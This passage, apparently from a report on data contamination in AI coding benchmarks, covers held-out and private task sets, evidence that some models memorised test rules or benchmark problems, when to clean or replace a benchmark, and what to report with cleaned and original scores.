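SWE-bench-secret has 457 tasks from three popular GitHub projects. Kio withheld only the list of tasks. Researchers submit their agents to a server, which runs them and returns results with identifying details removed. This prevents researchers from tuning an agent to the tasks, but a model may still have trained on the projects and their fixes, which are public. The set therefore includes tasks from 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models in the study.

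The 858 held-out tasks of SWE-Bench Pro have the same weakness. According to Deng and colleagues, they come from 12 open-source projects, so their fixes are public even though the task list is not. The projects' copyleft licences do not stop other projects from copying the code. *AgentSeal*, an audit posted on the forum of the AI platform Hugging Face, examined the 731 public tasks. It estimates that about 75% of the gold patches are in the current main version of their project, and it found text from 234 of them (32%) in other public repositories.

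The audit does not show that any model trained on these copies. Many of the copies have no known date, and some may be forks or products of later evaluations. But 75% is close to the 65% to 74% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that BenchChecker flagged for recent models, so the fixes in SWE-Bench Pro appear to be about as easy to find in public code as those in SWE-bench Verified. The 276 commercial tasks, from 18 start-up companies, do not have this weakness.

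Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) withheld the solutions instead in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. Engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance specialists, wrote 100 new change requests for 87 open-source projects. They could not use bugs already fixed in public, and none of the solutions exist in the public code. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines. Toptal released 24 tasks and held back 76. A comparison with almost 500,000 task records from 93 public datasets found no duplicates.

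Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still know the projects well. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, while the other five models scored between 32.2% and 46.5%. These scores are low partly because the researchers chose final tasks to be hard for current models, so the scores can't be used to estimate how inflated other benchmarks are.

### What outsiders can no longer check

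An independent researcher can rerun only the 24 public tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's 95% confidence interval is ±4.7 points on all 100 tasks, and would be about ±9.6 points on 24 equally variable tasks. A successful rerun would therefore confirm the score only roughly. It could not confirm which of the top two models is better, and the difference between them is not statistically significant even on all 100 tasks (p = 0.20).

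The withheld tasks can help detect later leaks, because a model that does much better on public tasks than on equally hard withheld ones may have trained on the public tasks. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, though, the 95% margin of error on this difference would be about 11 points. For SWE-Bench Pro, with 731 public and 858 held-out tasks, it would be about 4 points at a pass rate of 80%. That figure doesn't account for the two sets using different projects.

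Keeping tasks secret also hides faulty ones. OpenAI, Dan and colleagues, and others could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they had the public tasks and tests. If the held-out tasks are broken at the same 30% rate, about 257 of them have faults that outsiders cannot find. Toptal checked its own tasks by requiring every reference solution to get full marks and the unchanged project to get none, and a senior engineer reviewed each task. But only 35 of the 100 tasks came with an alternative correct solution to check that the tests were not too strict.

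The most private benchmarks also tend to be small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from private code licensed from other businesses. The best system scored 38.8%. Eight attempts per task make the result fairly stable for those ten tasks, but each task accounts for 10 points of the score. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* is a compromise, with 50 public and 50 private tasks.

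Researchers who test a model through its developer's interface reveal even private tasks to the developer, except for the gold patch and the tests.

### Signs of leaks in the newest benchmarks

Models can become familiar with a new benchmark within months. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repeated two earlier studies that suggest this. In the first, *MaxxBench* (October 2026), Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed 89 tasks from DeepSWE, the benchmark of newly written tasks that Anthropic had recently begun to report. They altered each task's requirements or starting code, for example by asking for lowercase file names, and updated the solutions and tests to match. Many agents scored much lower on the changed tasks.

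Qin and colleagues found the same in two models:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

By themselves, these drops are weak evidence of leakage. The changed tasks may simply be harder, and no model in the comparison is known to have been trained without DeepSWE. A developer could also have trained a model on similar tasks but not on the benchmark's own. Qin and colleagues treat the drops as a sign of such tuning, not as proof that test examples leaked.

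Results on ExpertCrowd-SWE fit the suspicion for one model. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was within 0.9 points of the leader on DeepSWE but 34.8 points behind on ExpertCrowd-SWE, their own benchmark. The two benchmarks also differ in scoring and software, so familiarity with DeepSWE is only one possible reason.

The other study gives stronger evidence. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported in November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro seemed to have learned hidden rules from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model presented rules found only in the hidden tests as part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did so. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the hidden rule.

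Qin and colleagues tested both models again, with one attempt per task and another model as judge. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) and Kimi K3 in 1 (1.6%). The difference has a p-value between 0.008 and 0.02 by McNemar's test, depending on whether Kimi K3's one task is among the nine. When the researchers wrote the start of each model's reasoning to make it list its instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 (51.5%) for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 (9.1%) for Kimi K3.

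Some of these rules could be good guesses. In a task on writing four-part harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Choral music has customary ranges, so a model could know them without having seen the tests. The model's behavior in a task on measuring radioactivity in food is harder to explain as general knowledge. It considered an extra calculation step but rejected it, citing an instruction it had not been given. Its answer without that step passed the hidden test.

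The difference between the two models and the experiment with the edited file make guessing an unlikely explanation for all the cases. They suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro had trained on the tests or on material derived from them, but they don't show how this happened. The effect on its score is unknown. Moonshot, the model's developer, reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). If the model solved all nine tasks only because it knew the rules, its pass rate on the 63 tasks would be 14.3 percentage points too high. This is the most that the recall detected by the judge could have added, but the full effect could be larger because a model can also use a rule without stating it.

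### Old benchmarks that one model has learned by heart

Qin and colleagues also tested four base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other test questions that were not in the input, along with the reference answers. On HumanEval, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems and their reference programs word for word, including the misspelling "examble". The share was 73.8% for MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Hy3-preview-Base.

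Cleaning HumanEval would leave about 149 of its 164 problems for DeepSeek but only 6 for ERNIE. HumanEval+ has the same problems with more tests, but ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of it, probably because its reference programs differ from HumanEval's. The low figure therefore does not mean that HumanEval+ is a clean substitute.

When the researchers counted every reproduced answer as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This adjustment assumes that ERNIE would have failed every leaked question without the leak. If it could have solved about 70% of the questions for which it lost credit, it would still have tied with the best of the other three, so the reversal of the ranking is uncertain even though the leak is beyond doubt.

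### When cleaning is worth it

Cleaning faulty tasks helps most while a benchmark still has many sound tasks that the best systems fail. The table compares the number of failures with the number of known faults.

| Benchmark | Best score | Tasks the best system failed | Tasks known to be faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 80.9% | About 96 | About 82 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 | 80.3% | 144 | 200 to 249 |
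| SWE-Bench Pro V2, October 2026 | 99.4% | 4 | None reported |

On the first two benchmarks, faulty tasks could account for most or all of the best system's failures. Removing or repairing these tasks makes the score more accurate but doesn't add harder tasks, so a developer that wants to compare the strongest systems needs a new benchmark. A repaired benchmark may be more useful to a company choosing between cheaper models.

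Whether to clean or replace a benchmark with leaked samples depends on how many samples remain after the leaked ones are removed. Removing the three HumanEval problems that Zhou and colleagues found in StarCoder's training data leaves the benchmark almost intact. If most tasks have leaked to most models, as appears to have happened with SWE-bench Verified, the subset that is clean for all models is too small to distinguish similar systems, so replacing the benchmark is better. Replacement is also better when nobody can tell which tasks have leaked, unless leakage is expected to have a small effect on scores compared with the differences being studied.

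Cleaning can also keep new scores comparable with old ones, but replacement does not, so it makes sense to run several older systems on both benchmarks before retiring the old one.

Replacing a benchmark is worth the effort only if the new one's solutions are new or private, it has enough tasks to measure the gaps that researchers care about, and someone other than its owner can inspect the tests. No benchmark described here fully meets all three conditions. Developers could come closer by testing on withheld tasks and publishing each batch once they stop using it. Outsiders could then check the tests behind past scores, and the tasks in current use would stay private.

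## How should results on original and cleaned versions be reported?

Researchers who clean a benchmark can report scores on both the original and cleaned versions. If they report only the cleaned score, readers can't compare it with earlier papers, and reporting only the original score repeats any error that the leaked samples caused. Reporting both avoids these problems only if readers can tell which tasks each score covers, and the benchmark's name is often too vague to make this clear.

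### One name, several task lists

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but many published scores cover fewer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how this research group runs the benchmark, documents several versions of the task list. Epoch AI uses 484 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its systems. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models.

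These omissions have technical causes unrelated to leakage. Epoch AI estimates that its own omission of 16 tasks hardly matters, since GPT-5 Mini would score 59.8% on the shorter list and 59.9% on the full one. The largest possible difference is 3.2 percentage points, for a model that solved every other task and none of the 16. That is unlikely, because models have solved 11 of the 16 in at least one run.

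OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 74.9%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* states that all its SWE-bench runs use 477 of the 500 tasks. On all 500, the score would be 71.5% if GPT-5 failed the 23 omitted tasks and 76.1% if it solved them. This affects the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% that OpenAI later took as a sign of slowing progress. If the first figure is GPT-5's and the second covers all 500 tasks, the true rise was between about 5 and 9 points.

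Other names are just as ambiguous. SWE-Bench+ refers to two different datasets, and researchers have used one Defects4J release with 483 bugs and another with 835. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* is a separate leaderboard with a nearly identical name. SWE-bench itself has two comparisons called SWE-bench Verified, one for complete systems of any design and one for language models.

Scores can also stop being comparable even when the task list stays the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It called the new version 2.0.0, re-evaluated key models and removed older results from its default graph. It released later changes that it did not expect to affect scores as versions 2.0.1 to 2.0.3. Publishers of cleaned benchmarks could number their releases the same way, so that readers know not to compare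 scores from versions with different first digits.

### What the guidelines ask for

Sallou, Durieux and Panichella (2023), in *Breaking the Silence*, made some of the earliest recommendations for software engineering research. They advised researchers to run each prompt several times and to publish the prompts, the model version and the date of each query. They also recommended testing the model again on rewritten code that behaves like the original.

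To demonstrate this, they had ChatGPT-3.5 write tests for two Java methods from Defects4J. Then they renamed the methods and their inputs, removed the documentation and tried again. For one method, the share of branches the tests covered did not change significantly. For the other, the tests covered 71% of the branches in the original, but none of the tests for the rewritten version compiled. Two methods are too few to measure leakage, and the missing documentation may have made the task harder. Still, readers who saw only the original results would not have known about the failure.

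*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and 20 colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed advice and separates what researchers "must" do from what they "should" do. Researchers must report the exact model version, the settings they chose and the date of the study, and they must discuss how leakage could have affected the results. If they adapt an existing benchmark, they should document the changes and report scores on both versions "where feasible". A paper can therefore meet the requirement on leakage by discussing it, without reporting a second score.

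In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a stricter rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require and what they did to limit leakage. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report the score on that part.

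Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark but did not describe the tasks. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI published the results of its SWE-Bench Pro audit without labels for individual tasks. Other researchers therefore can't use the audit to remove the broken tasks and recalculate old scores.

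In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) provide a form to accompany each score. It covers results for subgroups of tasks, how the evaluators ran the model, five kinds of contamination, and whether others can generate fresh tasks. The evaluator marks each kind of contamination as "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable", and must give a reason for any "unknown": nobody outside the company can check, the evaluator did not check, or the information is confidential.

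One of the five kinds is an answer that the model finds during the test, for example in a project's git history. Angulo and colleagues argue that a benchmark's publisher can't rule this out in advance, because it depends on what the model could access in a particular run. The evaluator therefore has to report it with the score. The form relies on honest answers, since readers can't verify most of the entries.

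### How often researchers address leakage

Four surveys suggest that most published work falls well short of these proposals. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examined 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that the creators of 79.8% of them had not considered or handled contamination. Baltes and colleagues give the survey's figure as 82.5% of 572 benchmarks, apparently from an earlier version. Some of the benchmarks predate today's language models, so their creators had less reason to consider the problem.

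Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They judged that 47 of the papers definitely or probably had a leakage problem, but only 10 of those 47 discussed it. These 10 included 9 of the 20 papers with definite leakage, but only 1 of the 27 where the reviewers inferred it, for instance because the test data had been online before the model's training cutoff. The reviewers could not identify the exact model in 53 of the 72 papers.

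*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that developers had made information about this overlap available for only 9 of 30 models. Four of the nine had public training data, and developers had published overlap statistics for the other five.

Angulo and colleagues checked 38 documents, including system cards and benchmark papers, many of them from outside software engineering. Two documents (about 5%) fully described their controls against direct leakage of test items, and 21% at least mentioned such controls. No document addressed all five kinds of contamination. These rates are approximate because the two people who classified the documents often disagreed. Most of their remaining disagreements about contamination during the test were over whether the question applied.

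### A minimal report

A much shorter report than a full audit trail would let readers compare an original score with a cleaned one. It needs five items.

- The benchmark version and the identifiers of the tasks behind each score. A task count is not enough, because two subsets of 174 tasks can contain different tasks.
- The exact model version, its training cutoff and the date of the run. A clean list for one model may be wrong for another. The report should also state whether the cutoff is published or assumed.
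- The detection method and its error rates. A subset that its authors call clean may still contain many leaked samples. If the error rates come from tests on another model, the report should name that model.
- Both scores and the difference between them, each with a confidence interval.
- The result for every task and every attempt. Other researchers can then rescore the system when someone finds more leaks or faulty tests, and can make paired comparisons on the tasks that are clean for two systems.

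Checking whether the intervals for the full and cleaned scores overlap can mislead, because the clean tasks are part of the full benchmark and so the two scores are not independent. The interval for the difference is simpler to calculate from the flagged and clean tasks, which do not overlap. The drop is the share of tasks flagged, q, times the difference between the flagged and clean pass rates, so its standard error is q × √(SE_flagged² + SE_clean²).

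Task-by-task results are rarely published. Cao and colleagues found that 80.0% of code benchmarks came without logs. Publishing complete patches puts more copies of the solutions online, where model developers may collect them as training data. A list of which tasks a model passed and failed is enough for rescoring and reveals no solutions.

### The report filled in for one system

A reader can already complete part of this report for TRAE with Doubao-Seed, the best SWE-bench Verified system in the BenchChecker study. The counts come from Wu and colleagues' published results table, and the intervals are calculated from those counts. The last column lists what is missing from that table.

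| Item | Entry | Not in the results table |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks, of which 174 are clean | Identifiers of the 174 tasks |
| System | TRAE with Doubao-Seed | Exact model version, number of attempts, access to the internet and git history |
| Dates | On the leaderboard by October 2025 | Training cutoff and date of the run |
| Detection method | BenchChecker, similarity threshold 0.7 | – |
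| Error rates | For StarCoder2: 97.9% of leaked tasks found, 9.0% of clean tasks flagged | Rates for Doubao-Seed, which outsiders can't measure |
| Original score | 394/500 = 78.8% (95% interval 75% to 82%) | – |
| Clean score | 130/174 = 74.7% (68% to 81%) | – |
| Drop | 4.1 points (−1.0 to 9.1) | – |
| Results by task | Totals for four levels of difficulty | Pass or fail for each task |

The interval for the drop includes zero, so this system's results alone do not show that it did worse on clean tasks. Wu and colleagues report a relative drop of 5.2% without an interval, which makes the drop look more certain than it is. The interval also accounts only for chance variation, not for wrong flags or differences in difficulty, so a full report should also include the difficulty-adjusted drop of 1.2 points.

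The most useful addition would be the list of 174 tasks. Wu and colleagues chose this leaderboard partly because its submissions come with detailed logs. With the list, other researchers could use those logs to check the clean score and compare TRAE with any other submission on the same tasks.

### What a second score costs

If the cleaned version only leaves tasks out, reporting both scores doesn't require a second run. The researcher can run the full benchmark once and then recalculate the score without the flagged tasks.

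Finding the leaks takes the most work, but one group can do it for many others. For example, BenchChecker's search for surviving fixes requires only the model's training cutoff, not its answers. A benchmark's publisher could therefore list the period when each fix was in the code. Researchers could then look up which fixes were present at their model's cutoff, although they would still need evidence that the model had trained on the project.

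Repaired or rewritten tasks require new runs, and researchers may no longer have access to an older model. Even then, they can often rescore part of the old results. For example, the repair of SWE-Bench Pro left 251 of the public tasks unchanged. Researchers who have the old results for each task can compare old and new systems on those 251 without rerunning the old systems, as long as the rules on internet access and project history were the same.

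### Choosing the better score

Another objection is that authors with two scores will emphasise the higher one. Suppose leakage has no effect, and authors always report the higher of a score on 500 tasks and a score on a clean subset of 174. With pass rates like those of TRAE, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the reported score would be too high by 0.4 × 2.6, or about 1 point on average. On a crowded leaderboard, that would be enough to overtake several close rivals. The gain would be larger with more cleaned versions to choose from.

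Requiring authors to report both the original and clean scores makes it harder for them to pick the more favorable one without readers noticing. Authors should also name their main score before they run the system. They can use the original score to compare with older papers, or the clean score to support a claim about tasks the model has not seen, if the clean subset is large enough.

Authors could still adjust the list of leaked tasks after seeing the results, for example by trying several similarity thresholds. Angulo and colleagues' form addresses a similar problem with subgroups of tasks by having evaluators state whether the subgroups came with the benchmark, whether they fixed them before scoring, or whether they defined them afterwards. Reporting the same information for a clean subset would let readers see whether its authors could have chosen the tasks to suit the score.
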